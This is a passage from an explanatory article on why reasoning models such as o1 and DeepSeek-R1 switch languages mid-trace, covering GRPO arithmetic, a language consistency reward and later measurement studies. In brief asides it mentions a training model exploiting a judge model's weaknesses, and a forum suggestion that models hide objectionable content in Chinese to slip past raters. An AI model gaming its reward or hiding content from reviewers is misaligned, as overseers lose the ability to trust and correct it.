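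Paul's "easier mappings" are harder to test because he did not define them. The most natural reading is that some problems are easier to solve correctly in Chinese, however many tokens it takes, so measuring length would not settle this part of his claim. A researcher could instead use constrained decoding to compare the share of right answers with and without Chinese tokens.

### How far the Hindi and Thai objection goes

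TechCrunch reported that other experts rejected the data-vendor explanation because o1 was "just as likely" to switch to Hindi, Thai or another language as to Chinese. The passage gives no counts and no example of o1 writing Hindi or Thai. The better-documented posts from users, those of Nero and Jain, were about Chinese.

One confirmed switch into Thai would refute the claim that bought Chinese examples cause every switch. It would do little against the weaker claim that they cause most of them, since a model can have picked up a strong habit from contractors and weaker ones from the rest of its training text. Choosing between these possibilities takes frequencies. Call the share of switches that go into Chinese s, and let c be the share that would go into Chinese if OpenAI had bought no Chinese examples. If a proportion w of all switches comes from bought examples, and those are all into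 Chinese, then

s = w + (1 − w) × c, which gives w = (s − c) / (1 − c)

Suppose c is 40%. If 90% of the observed switches were into Chinese, bought examples could account for up to 83% of all switches (0.5 / 0.6). If only 40% were into Chinese, bought examples would have nothing left to explain. The 83% is an upper limit because other causes, such as token efficiency, might also favour Chinese. In January 2025 outsiders knew neither s nor c. They could have estimated s by running many prompts, but c depends on OpenAI's training data. An open model trained without bought examples could have provided a rough substitute for c.

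The phrase "just as likely" is also ambiguous. It may mean that half of all switches go into languages other than Chinese, which would be compatible with a sizeable contribution from contractors if c were low. Or it may mean that a switch into Thai is as likely as one into Chinese. That would be a serious problem for Xiao's explanation. It would also be a problem for the view that languages appear in proportion to their share of the training text, because the web contains far more Chinese than Thai.

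The objection also weakens the alternative that TechCrunch offered. After mentioning Hindi and Thai, it reported the experts' view that reasoning models might simply use whichever languages are most efficient for them. Hindi and Thai generally take more tokens than English for the same content, because developers choose the entries in a model's vocabulary largely by how often they occur in the training text, and text in these languages is comparatively scarce. If o1 switched into them as readily as into Chinese, saving tokens could not be the reason. The objection therefore counts at least as heavily against Paul's explanation as against Xiao's. Wang's explanation is easier to reconcile with it, provided that the Hindi appeared on subjects that o1's training text covered mostly in Hindi.

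### What outsiders could check

Luca Soldaini, a research scientist at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, told TechCrunch, in a passage quoted by Slashdot, that nobody can verify such an observation about a deployed system because the models are so opaque. Soldaini argued that the episode showed why companies should be open about how they build AI systems. The Allen Institute has an interest in this argument because it publishes the training data of its own OLMo models, but the warning is hard to fault in the case of o1. Outsiders would have needed OpenAI's records to learn whether the company had bought training examples from China and what was in them.

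Other questions about o1 were easier to answer than Soldaini suggested. Users could have estimated how often the displayed reasoning changed language and into which languages. OpenAI publishes the software that divides text into tokens for its models, so anyone could have compared how many tokens Chinese and English versions of a passage use without seeing o1's trace. Researchers could examine the remaining explanations in models with published weights, where they can read the whole trace and block particular languages. The results would show what can make a reasoning model switch, but applying them to o1 would mean assuming that OpenAI had trained it in a similar way.

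None of the people quoted in the coverage proposed that reinforcement learning itself was the cause, although OpenAI had said it trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning. If this training lets the language of the reasoning drift, switching should become more common during training, even if the developer uses no bought examples. Only a company with access to its own model throughout training could easily check this. DeepSeek published an account of language mixing in its own model later that month.

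## January 2025: DeepSeek describes the behaviour in its own model

About a week after TechCrunch's article on o1, DeepSeek released R1. The model's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists language mixing among the problems met in training. DeepSeek's researchers knew far more about R1 than the people who had commented on o1 knew about that model, because they could read every trace and had chosen the training themselves. They also published the weights of R1 and of an earlier experimental model, R1-Zero.

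R1-Zero is the more useful model for judging the explanations people had offered for o1. DeepSeek taught it to reason without worked solutions written for the purpose, so it could not have learned to switch languages from contractors.

In January 2025 DeepSeek wrote only that R1-Zero mixed languages. It later identified the languages as English and Chinese and suggested a cause, first in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), which *Nature* published that September, and again in a January 2026 revision of the technical report.

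### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It then applied reinforcement learning to this model without first doing supervised fine-tuning.

A base model only continues text, so DeepSeek put each question into a short English template that an answer would naturally follow. The template describes a conversation between a user and an assistant, in which the assistant first thinks about the problem and then replies, with one pair of markers around the reasoning and another around the answer. DeepSeek deliberately gave no advice on how to reason, and the template doesn't specify any particular language.

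The training used two rewards. The accuracy reward was 1 for a correct mathematics answer or working code and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers*. The model earned the format reward by putting its reasoning between the markers. DeepSeek said in the 2026 revision that it weighted the two equally.

These rewards did not depend on whether a person could read the trace. DeepSeek chose not to have a second model judge R1-Zero's text, because a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A commenter in the November forum thread had suggested that models learn to put objectionable content in Chinese because human raters let it pass. That cannot explain the behaviour in R1-Zero, which mixed languages without any training on ratings.

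DeepSeek did not reward brevity, and R1-Zero's average response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. Saving tokens is therefore unlikely to explain why the model switched into Chinese.

As the model's reasoning grew longer, its share of correct answers on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The extra length alone may have caused some of the language mixing that DeepSeek saw.

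DeepSeek did not publish how often R1-Zero mixed languages. It did count how often the model used ten words associated with second thoughts, such as "wait" and "mistake", and found them five to seven times as often late in training as at the start. Counting Chinese characters in answers to English questions would have been just as easy. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025), a study of how reinforcement learning affects reasoning in several languages, notes that DeepSeek did not quantify the extent or direction of the drift.

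### How GRPO compares answers

The reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek used is called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm compares them with one another. In a smaller experiment on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek used groups of 16. Each answer gets a score called its advantage:

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

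Here r(i) is the total reward of answer i. Subtracting the mean has the same purpose as subtracting b in the simplest version of RLVR. The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are, and dividing by it puts easy and hard questions on the same scale. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future.

Suppose the model writes four answers to an English question, all in the right format. Two are correct and two are wrong. One answer in each pair is entirely in English, and 20% of the words in the other are Chinese. With one point for accuracy and one for format, the correct answers earn 2 and the wrong ones earn 1. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for both correct answers and −1 for both wrong ones, whether or not they contain Chinese.

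The language can still drift if, on a harder question, only one of the four answers is correct and it happens to contain Chinese. That answer earns 2 while the others earn 1, so its advantage is +1.73, which applies to its Chinese words too. Such accidents should roughly cancel out over many questions, but if mixed-language answers are correct slightly more often than others, the drift will continue.

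GRPO also penalises the model for moving too far from a reference model, which at the start is the base model. If the base model rarely switches languages, the penalty discourages switching. But during training, DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference with the latest version of the model, every 400 steps in the 32-billion-parameter experiment. Any tendency to switch into Chinese that the model had picked up by then became part of the reference, so the penalty no longer discouraged it.

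### The cause that DeepSeek suggested

In the 2026 revision, DeepSeek attributed R1-Zero's language mixing to the base model's training data, which was mostly in Chinese and English. In the background notes to the Nature paper, it wrote more cautiously that the data "might be the cause". TechCrunch had reported a version of this multilingual-data explanation for o1, but DeepSeek knew what its own data contained.

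The training data can explain why the second language was Chinese rather than Persian, but it is less clear how it explains the amount of mixing. DeepSeek built its ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, from the same base model as R1-Zero, then fine-tuned it on examples and trained it on human preferences. R1-Zero skipped both stages, so it had less training that would favour answering in the user's language. DeepSeek did not report a comparison of language switches in the base model and R1-Zero on the same questions, which would have shown how much mixing reinforcement learning added.

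The template may also have contributed. According to the 2026 revision, all of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning questions were in Chinese or English. A Chinese question inside the English template makes a prompt in two languages, and a base model trained on many mixed-language documents could plausibly continue it in either language or both. DeepSeek did not discuss this possibility.

*Cross-lingual Collapse* offers some independent support for DeepSeek's view. In its experiments, reasoning under GRPO moved back towards the language that dominated pretraining. That pattern fits R1-Zero if the model, whose two main languages were English and Chinese, switched into the one the question was not in, but DeepSeek did not report how many switches went in each direction.

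### What DeepSeek changed for R1

DeepSeek wanted R1 to be as capable as R1-Zero and easier to read. It first collected several thousand long reasoning examples, which it called cold-start data, and fine-tuned the base model on them. Some were R1-Zero's own traces. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of the model, DeepSeek filtered these carefully and human annotators corrected them. DeepSeek discarded examples that were hard to read and, according to the 2026 revision, translated the traces into the language of the question.

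DeepSeek then ran the same kind of reinforcement learning (RL) as before, and the mixing came back. It wrote in January 2025 that R1's traces often mixed languages at this stage, "particularly when RL prompts involve multiple languages". This could mean that single prompts contained two languages, but more likely it means that some questions were in Chinese and others in English. The same weights produce the answers to both, so an update that makes a Chinese phrase more likely after a Chinese question could also make it slightly more likely after an English one. DeepSeek did not explain the mixing or give figures comparing prompts in one language with prompts in several.

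Its remedy was the language consistency reward:

r(language) = number of words in the target language / total number of words in the trace

A trace entirely in the target language earns 1, and one with no words in that language earns 0. DeepSeek did not define the target language in January 2025, but the translation of the cold-start examples suggests it meant the language of the question. It added the language reward to the accuracy reward at full weight. The table applies this calculation to the four answers from the earlier example.

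| Answer | Reward without the language term | Advantage | Reward with the language term | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all English | 2 | +1 | 3 | +1.18 |
| Correct, 20% Chinese | 2 | +1 | 2.8 | +0.78 |
| Wrong, all English | 1 | −1 | 2 | −0.78 |
| Wrong, 20% Chinese | 1 | −1 | 1.8 | −1.18 |

With the language term, the mean is 2.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.51. (This standard deviation is calculated by dividing the sum of squared differences by four, the size of the group. DeepSeek did not specify which type it used, and dividing by three would make every advantage about 13% smaller.) The correct answer in English now has a larger advantage than the correct answer with some Chinese. But the mixed answer's advantage is still positive, so the update still makes its Chinese words more likely.

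The effect of the language reward depends heavily on the other answers in the group. If the only correct answer is the mixed-language one, it gets 2.8 and the three wrong English answers get 2 each. Its advantage is +1.73, the same as without the language reward, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change.

If all four answers are correct, they all earn the same reward without the language reward, and the model learns nothing from the question. With the language reward, the two English answers get an advantage of +1 and the two mixed answers get −1. These advantages would be the same if the mixed answers had only 2% Chinese instead of 20%. The language reward should therefore have the most influence on questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and the least on questions where a rare correct answer contains Chinese.

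Because the three rewards are added with equal weight, reasoning entirely in the wrong language lowers the total as much as a wrong answer does. For an English question, a correct answer reasoned entirely in Chinese earns 2 points, one for accuracy and one for format, and a wrong answer reasoned in English also earns 2, one for format and one for language. A single Chinese word in a trace of 5,000 words lowers the reward by 0.0002 points, which matters only when the other answers in the group have almost identical rewards. Such training should make long Chinese passages much rarer, but stray words like those users saw in DeepSeek's preview could survive.

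After this stage, DeepSeek used the partly trained model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples and, as a further precaution, discarded any with mixed languages. It then fine-tuned the base model again on the remaining data and about 200,000 examples of other kinds. A last round of reinforcement learning added models that scored helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness model scored only the final part of each response, which DeepSeek calls a summary. This summary is R1's own answer, unlike the summaries that OpenAI shows in place of a trace.

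Even with these measures, R1 did not always keep to the user's language. In January 2025 DeepSeek warned that it had optimised the model for Chinese and English, and that R1 might reason and answer in English when a user wrote in another language. This is a form of language mixing even though the model does not switch languages partway through. A Nature Asia (2025) press release on the September paper still listed occasional mixing among the model's limitations.

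### Training with and without the language reward

In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that the language reward had slightly reduced performance in ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system to see what difference it makes. It did not identify the model or the tests. Later versions of the paper describe an experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters that DeepSeek had made by distilling R1 into one of Alibaba's Qwen models. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning with and without the language reward.

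The share of words in the target language fell gradually during training without the reward and remained stable with it. Scores on the mathematics test were comparable in the two runs, while scores on the coding test were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek plotted the results as curves and described them in words, but stated no values and did not mention repeating either run.

The gradual fall is the best evidence from DeepSeek that reinforcement learning can itself increase language mixing, because the small model did not habitually switch languages before that training. DeepSeek wrote that it used the same cold-start data for this model as for R1, whereas the January 2025 report described fine-tuning the distilled models on the 800,000 later examples. In both cases, DeepSeek had screened the examples for readability before using them for training.

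Longer traces are also a weaker explanation here than for R1-Zero, because the share of foreign words need not rise with length. That share would rise only if the model tended to stay in the other language after switching.

The experiment is limited evidence about Chinese in English reasoning. The consistency measure falls when English appears in a trace for a Chinese question as well as when Chinese appears in a trace for an English one, and DeepSeek did not separate the two cases. The result also comes from one small model, built on a base model from the Qwen team, whose QwQ model had the same fault, so a model with other pretraining data might have behaved differently.

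The slight loss in coding could mean that mixing Chinese and English helped the model solve programming problems, and that the language reward removed this benefit. But the loss could also have occurred if mixing were useless, because the language reward changes the model's weights even when every answer in a group is correct, for reasons unrelated to solving problems. Programs also consist largely of English words, so if the reward counted them, a Chinese trace that quoted a lot of code would have lost reward without any real change of language. DeepSeek did not say how it treated code. The comparable mathematics scores suggest that any benefit from mixing was small or limited to certain tasks.

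DeepSeek kept the reward despite the loss because people found the traces easier to read.

### What R1-Zero means for the data-vendor explanation

Xiao had attributed o1's Chinese to reasoning examples bought from companies in China. DeepSeek found that R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English even though it was trained without any such examples. This removes the main reason for inferring from o1's Chinese that OpenAI had bought Chinese data, though OpenAI may still have done so.

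DeepSeek acknowledged that its base model had already seen a lot of reasoning in pretraining, because the web contains many worked solutions to mathematics and coding problems. It also acknowledged that some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but wrote that it had not deliberately included them. Gibney (2025), in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, also reported DeepSeek's position that R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' output.

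This qualification gives Xiao's explanation little support. DeepSeek's pretraining text consisted of web pages and e-books and ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so any OpenAI answers in it must have come from earlier models. Private examples that contractors wrote for American companies would not normally have appeared on public web pages. R1-Zero's pretraining data therefore contained plenty of reasoning, but not the purchased examples that Xiao meant.

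The lack of a switching rate for R1-Zero is a more serious gap, because bought examples could make switching more frequent even if they aren't necessary for it. Researchers who later counted switches in both models found fewer in R1-Zero than in R1. R1 cannot replace R1-Zero in the argument, because human annotators had worked on its cold-start examples. But this difference does not show that the annotators' work caused the extra switches, because R1's reinforcement learning also started from a different model and used a different reward.

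R1-Zero is also a poor guide to how often o1 would have switched into Chinese without bought examples. R1-Zero's pretraining data was mostly in English and Chinese, so when it left English, it would be expected to switch to Chinese nearly every time. Users also reported that o1 switched into Persian, which suggests that it had learned enough of several languages to switch into them. DeepSeek's explanation could apply to such a model if its rewards also ignored the language of the reasoning trace, but OpenAI has not said whether it rewarded o1 for keeping to one language.

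## 2025: researchers measure language switching in open models

By the end of January 2025, nobody had published a reliable count of language switches. Users had posted examples they noticed, and DeepSeek had described R1-Zero's language mixing without measuring it. Between May and July, three research groups gave fixed sets of questions to reasoning models, nearly all with published weights, and used software to identify the languages in the reasoning traces. The two groups that included English questions found that models almost always reasoned about these in English. Most of the mixing occurred on questions in other languages. Chinese reasoning about an English question, the case that had made the news, was the rarest one they measured.

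### Entropy as a measure of mixing

In May, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) compared twelve models in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*: DeepSeek-R1 and six smaller models distilled from it; QwQ-32B (the successor to QwQ-32B-Preview) and three Qwen3 models, all from Alibaba; and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The researchers used knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies and the solver has to work out which. The puzzles had two to eight characters and came in English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. The researchers also used multiple-choice exam questions on 18 subjects in 15 languages.

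They split each trace at its line breaks and ran a language identifier called fastText on every line. This gave the share of lines in each language, which they averaged over all the traces in a set. They then calculated the entropy of the averaged shares:

H = −Σ p(k) × log p(k)

Here p(k) is the share of language k, and the sum runs over all the languages. In the researchers' example, 50% of the lines are in English, 30% in Chinese and 20% in French. With logarithms to base 2, the three terms are 0.500, 0.521 and 0.464, so the entropy is about 1.49. It would be 0 if every line were in one language, 1 for an even split between two and 1.58 for an even split among three. Natural logarithms would make every value 31% lower, so the figures are mainly useful for comparing models within the study.

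Entropy misses some of what users had noticed. A trace written entirely in Chinese for an English question has an entropy of 0. A single Chinese word in an English line usually goes uncounted because the identifier gives the whole line one label, so entropy would have missed most of the stray words in DeepSeek's preview model. The averaging can also produce high entropy when no trace changes language. If a model answers half of the Hindi questions entirely in Hindi and half entirely in English, the entropy is 1.

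### Which questions produced mixing

When the question was in English or Chinese, the traces stayed mostly in that language. On the puzzles, R1's entropy was 0.02 for English questions and 0.08 for Chinese ones, compared with 0.22 for Hindi and 0.48 for French. It was also very low for Arabic (0.06) and Japanese (0.01). Entropy is the same whether a trace is entirely in the question's language or entirely in English, so R1 may have done either with the Arabic and Japanese questions.

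The extra languages were mostly English and Chinese. On Arabic questions, the largest distilled model produced lines that the software labelled as Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese. Some of the Persian may be a labelling error, because Persian and Arabic share most of their letters. The final answers kept to the language of the question much more than the traces did. Wang and colleagues attributed this to training that rewards or supervises the answer but not the reasoning.

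*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, April 2026) extended the comparison to about 7,000 traces from 15 models in 18 languages. Lin and Jurgens measured mixing only on non-English questions because English ones do not usually cause it. Questions in most other languages led to reasoning mainly in English, but Arabic, Hindi and Thai questions often led to reasoning mainly in Chinese, with some of the question's language mixed in. These three languages are unrelated to Chinese and to one another, so similarity between languages does not explain the pattern.

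Models also mixed languages more on harder problems. Entropy mostly rose with the number of characters in the puzzles, and it rose from elementary to college level in the exam questions. The table gives the average entropy in mathematics for four of the models Wang and colleagues tested.

| Model | Elementary | High school | College |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
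| R1 distilled into Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The other nine models in this comparison all scored between 0.35 and 0.40 in college mathematics, and Gemini scored above that range even on elementary questions. With base-2 logarithms, a score of 0.84 corresponds to a split of about 73 to 27 between two languages, and 0.35 to a split of about 93 to 7. Google has not published Gemini's weights or training data, so outsiders cannot find out why its scores are higher. The analysis covered only traces that ended in a final answer, which on the puzzles included all of R1's outputs but only 57% to 71% of Gemini's, depending on the difficulty.

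Science and mathematics subjects had higher entropy than the humanities and social sciences, although the models' accuracy suggested that the science and mathematics questions were not generally harder. This fits both Xiao's data-vendor explanation and Tiezhen Wang's idea that models associate subjects with languages. The language-identification software may also have contributed. Wang and colleagues labelled a line "unknown" when the software was less than 50% confident, and these lines were usually mixed or mostly symbols. If the calculation counted "unknown" as a language, formulas alone would raise the entropy in mathematics and physics.

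### The language of the inner layers

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models with a technique called the logit lens. A model processes each token in a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, which roughly shows which token the model would choose if it stopped there. The researchers recorded the script of the top token at each layer.

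For Hindi puzzles, the top tokens in the 70-billion-parameter model were mostly in the Latin alphabet, and Hindi script appeared only in the last layers. As the puzzles got harder, the share of Latin-alphabet tokens grew in both the layers and the written trace. Across difficulty levels, the correlation between these two shares was between 0.72 and 0.996 for Arabic and Hindi questions in three models. The researchers concluded that language mixing reflects the models' internal preferences.

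Raj Mehta had suggested in January that o1 reasons with concepts that belong to no particular language. The logit lens results fit that idea poorly, at least for this model, because the intermediate layers favoured one script. But the evidence that this preference causes language switching is limited. There were only seven difficulty levels, and any two quantities that rise with difficulty will be correlated. It is also unclear which causes which, because once a model has written a few lines in English, its layers will naturally favour English for the next word. Finally, an internal preference for the Latin alphabet can explain why Hindi reasoning drifts into English, but not why English reasoning drifts into Chinese.

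### What models pick up from worked examples

Three of the distilled models could be compared with the models DeepSeek started from. On the puzzles, distillation raised the average entropy from 0.07 to 0.23 in the 70-billion-parameter model, from 0.17 to 0.26 in the 32-billion model and from 0.10 to 0.18 in the 14-billion model. R1, the teacher, scored 0.15, lower than all three distilled models. For English questions, the entropy stayed between 0.00 and 0.02 throughout.

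The students cannot simply have copied R1's switches, because DeepSeek discarded mixed-language traces before training the students. Wang and colleagues suggested that the training examples were mostly in English and Chinese, and that the students learned to rely on those languages for reasoning. A student that has seen long reasoning in only two languages may reason in them even when it gets a question in French.

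*Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (Yong, Adilazuarda, Mansurov and colleagues, also May 2025) studied s1, a family of models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that had received much less of the same kind of training. The developers of s1 had fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct chat models on 1,000 English questions with reasoning written by R1, without using reinforcement learning.

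The researchers gave these models 250 grade-school mathematics problems that people had translated into ten languages, and analysed language mixing in the Japanese, Russian, Thai and Chinese versions. The original Qwen models replied in the language of the question, even when the prompt included worked examples in English. After fine-tuning on a thousand examples, the models reasoned and answered mainly in English.

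At least 92.5% of the sentences in s1's reasoning were entirely in English. Most of the rest followed a pattern that Yong and colleagues called "quote-and-think". In one example, s1 was given a Japanese problem about how many rolls of fibre a robe needs if it takes two blue rolls and half as much white. The model reasoned in English, quoted the Japanese phrase about the white fibre, worked out that the Japanese word for "that" referred to the blue fibre, and concluded that the answer was three. It also considered how a different Japanese wording would have changed the answer.

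The habit came from the English training examples, 68.3% of which quoted phrases in this way. At least half of those copied words from the question. Such quotations go unnoticed when the question is in English, but each quotation from a Japanese question adds Japanese text to the trace, and a program that counts switches would record two, one into Japanese and one back to English. At least 70% of mixed sentences without quotation marks also contained phrases taken from the question. With Russian questions, the model more often wrote whole sentences in Russian before going back to English.

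s1 shows that worked examples can determine the language of the reasoning, which is the mechanism behind the data-vendor explanation, though none of this resembles an English conversation that unexpectedly switches into Chinese.

In 2026, Lin and Jurgens tested whether mixed-language examples teach a model to mix languages. They fine-tuned three reasoning models in seven languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Indonesian. Some of the training sets contained reasoning that mixed English with the target language. Either a stronger model had written the mixed reasoning, or the researchers had replaced random steps with translations. These examples caused almost no significant change in the mixing behaviours they measured, and training on plain translation changed those behaviours more. This is evidence against the assumption that any batch of mixed examples will teach a model to mix, although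 the models had already learned to reason and none of the seven languages was Chinese.

### Switch counts in the Qwen and DeepSeek families

In July, Yihao Li and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, which focuses on Chinese and English. It compares models from different stages of training in two families, one from Alibaba and one from DeepSeek. The researchers gave each model the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500 in both English and Chinese. They told the base and chat models to reason at length so that their outputs would be closer in length to those of the reasoning models.

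Their program removed formulas, digits, function names, single letters and the capital letters that label points in geometry. It then counted a switch wherever Chinese characters followed English words, or the reverse, in the remaining text. Unlike line-by-line entropy, this method detects a single foreign word.

| Model | Chinese questions with a switch | Share of tokens not in Chinese | English questions with a switch |
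|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 14.8% | 1.42% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (chat) | 8.8% | 0.23% | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (reasoning) | 77.4% | 4.28% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 29.2% | 0.48% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base (base) | 32.2% | 2.53% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 8.4% | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (reasoning) | 10.9% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 27.1% | 0.38% | 0.0% |

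QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages on 77.4% of the Chinese questions and averaged 7.22 switches per question across all of them. It switched on 0.6% of the English questions, or about 3 out of 500. No model in the table did so more often, apart from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which the researchers excluded from their interpretation because it often rambled off topic.

One of the rare English cases is a puzzle about an imaginary currency of Trinkets, Blinkets and Drinkets. QwQ-32B-Preview converted 56 Drinkets into Trinkets in English, then wrote 一致的结果是6 Trinkets ("the consistent result is 6 Trinkets") and continued in English. The Chinese phrase makes sense in context, as did the examples from DeepSeek's preview model.

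The switches from Chinese into English were often single technical words, such as "undefined" for a division by zero or "Pythagorean identity". The model also wrote stock phrases in English, including "wait a minute" and the heading "Final Answer". Occasionally, when it could not find a solution, it changed language completely, and it often still failed.

These rates probably understate what ordinary users would see, because the researchers set the temperature to zero, at which a model never picks an improbable Chinese word. They also tested only math problems and did not test o1. But even a very low rate would have given users many examples to post on social media. At a rate of 0.6%, a million English questions would have produced 6,000 traces containing Chinese.

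### Whether reinforcement learning triggers the switching

Li and colleagues identified reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as the training stage that leads to language mixing. They argued that base models switch languages a little, that supervised fine-tuning and training on human feedback suppress switching, and that RLVR brings it back because reasoning traces that mix languages reach the right answer more often.

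The Qwen family fits this account well. If multilingual data explains the switching, a model should switch occasionally before anyone trains it to reason, and the base model did, at a rate of 14.8% on Chinese questions. The chat model switched less, at 8.8%, and QwQ-32B-Preview, which Alibaba built from that chat model, switched far more.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLVR. Li and colleagues acknowledged that developers usually add other training stages, such as supervised fine-tuning, and called their claim preliminary. Switching fell sharply from QwQ-32B-Preview to QwQ-32B even though QwQ-32B also had RLVR, so other training choices matter a great deal. The researchers suspected that Alibaba had added a constraint on language.

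R1-Zero is the table's most direct test of whether RLVR alone causes switching, because DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. It switched on 10.9% of Chinese questions, against 8.4% for the chat model DeepSeek-V3, but that gap is about 12 questions out of 500 and could easily be due to chance. R1, which was also trained with a language consistency reward and several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, switched on 27.1%. If RLVR alone were the trigger, R1-Zero should have switched about as much as R1 or more.

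Longer traces account for only part of the difference. R1's reasoning on Chinese questions was about 30% longer than R1-Zero's. If a switch were equally likely at each token in both models, the extra length would raise R1-Zero's 10.9% to about 14%, half of R1's rate. R1's supervised fine-tuning could also have contributed, for instance by teaching it English stock phrases. Li and colleagues thought models in general might learn such phrases this way, but nobody has tested whether fine-tuning contributed to R1's switching.

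R1-Zero looks different when measured by the amount of foreign text. About 0.82% of its tokens on Chinese questions were in English, ten times the share for DeepSeek-V3 and twice the share for R1. It averaged about two switches in each affected trace, while R1 averaged about 16. R1-Zero seems to have switched rarely and written longer stretches of English, whereas R1 scattered English words through its reasoning. Some of R1-Zero's English may come from traces with no Chinese at all, which contain no switches. By this measure reinforcement learning did increase the use of a second language, but the proper baseline would be DeepSeek-V3-Base, which rambles too much to be usable.

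To observe the effect of RLVR directly, Li and colleagues examined successive versions of one model during training. They used Tina-Open-RS1, which another group had trained with GRPO from the smallest distilled version of R1, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They gave each version English problems from MATH500 and compared the average scores of mixed-language and single-language responses.

| Training step | Responses with mixing | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
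|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | none |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | none |

The share of responses that mixed languages rose from a quarter to 100%. Up to step 800, the mixed responses scored higher than the single-language ones, and GRPO reinforces mixing when that happens. At step 1,200 the single-language responses scored higher, which contradicts the researchers' statement that mixed responses consistently did better.

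All the percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests a small sample of 64 responses per step. They are also hard to reconcile with the main experiment, in which the two distilled versions of R1 tested never switched on an English question. The smallest distilled version already mixed languages in 25% of its responses to English questions before Tina's training began. Its size, a higher temperature or a difference in counting might explain this, but Li and colleagues did not discuss it. The table is the study's only direct evidence that reinforcement learning increases mixing on English questions, so the result needs repeating on a larger model.

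*Cross-lingual Collapse*, later retitled *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), had already provided a more controlled test in June. The researchers trained three small models with GRPO on grade-school mathematics problems translated into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian, and measured the language of the reasoning before and after training. On Ukrainian problems, the share of Ukrainian words in Llama-3.2-3B's reasoning fell from 83% to 0.3% as English replaced them, while accuracy rose from 54% to 71%. On Chinese problems, by contrast, the share of Chinese words hardly changed in Llama (95.5% to 94.1%) or Qwen2.5-1.5B (92.3% to 92.9%). It fell sharply only in OLMo 2, a model trained mostly on English.

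Qwen2.5-1.5B drifted away from Korean faster when it trained on harder problems. After 2,000 steps of training on easy Korean problems, 94% of its words were still Korean. When the researchers added harder problems, the share was 14.5%.

They also showed that chance plays a part in training, because a model occasionally solves a Ukrainian problem in English, and GRPO reinforces the solution if it is correct. When the researchers lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 during training, Llama produced fewer of these English solutions and kept 81% of its words in Ukrainian, but its accuracy was about five points lower. Adding a language consistency reward also stopped the drift into English but lowered accuracy somewhat.

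The Ukrainian share stayed near 80% when training also included Korean, Chinese and English problems. DeepSeek had reported more mixing when its training prompts involved several languages. These results may be compatible, since a model can reason mostly in Ukrainian and still mix in words from other languages, but training on prompts in several languages does not always increase language switching.

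Later papers have generally accepted that this kind of training encourages drift. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes GRPO-style training as known to amplify drift, and cites a small experiment in which rewarding accuracy alone reduced language consistency to zero. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a study of Japanese, reports that the makers of Magistral and MAI-Thinking-1 also used a language consistency reward to suppress switching, which suggests that the problem is not limited to DeepSeek.

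The controlled experiments therefore support the claim that RLVR can shift a model's reasoning towards a language in which it solves problems more reliably, here English. This is narrower than the claim Li and colleagues made. The experiments give no reason to expect a model with strong English to start using Chinese on English questions.

### Whether the switching improves the answers

Li and colleagues used constrained decoding to test whether switching languages helps QwQ-32B-Preview solve problems. Restricting the model to Chinese on the Chinese version of MATH500 reduced its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 of the 500 questions. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance (paired t-test, p = 0.0017).

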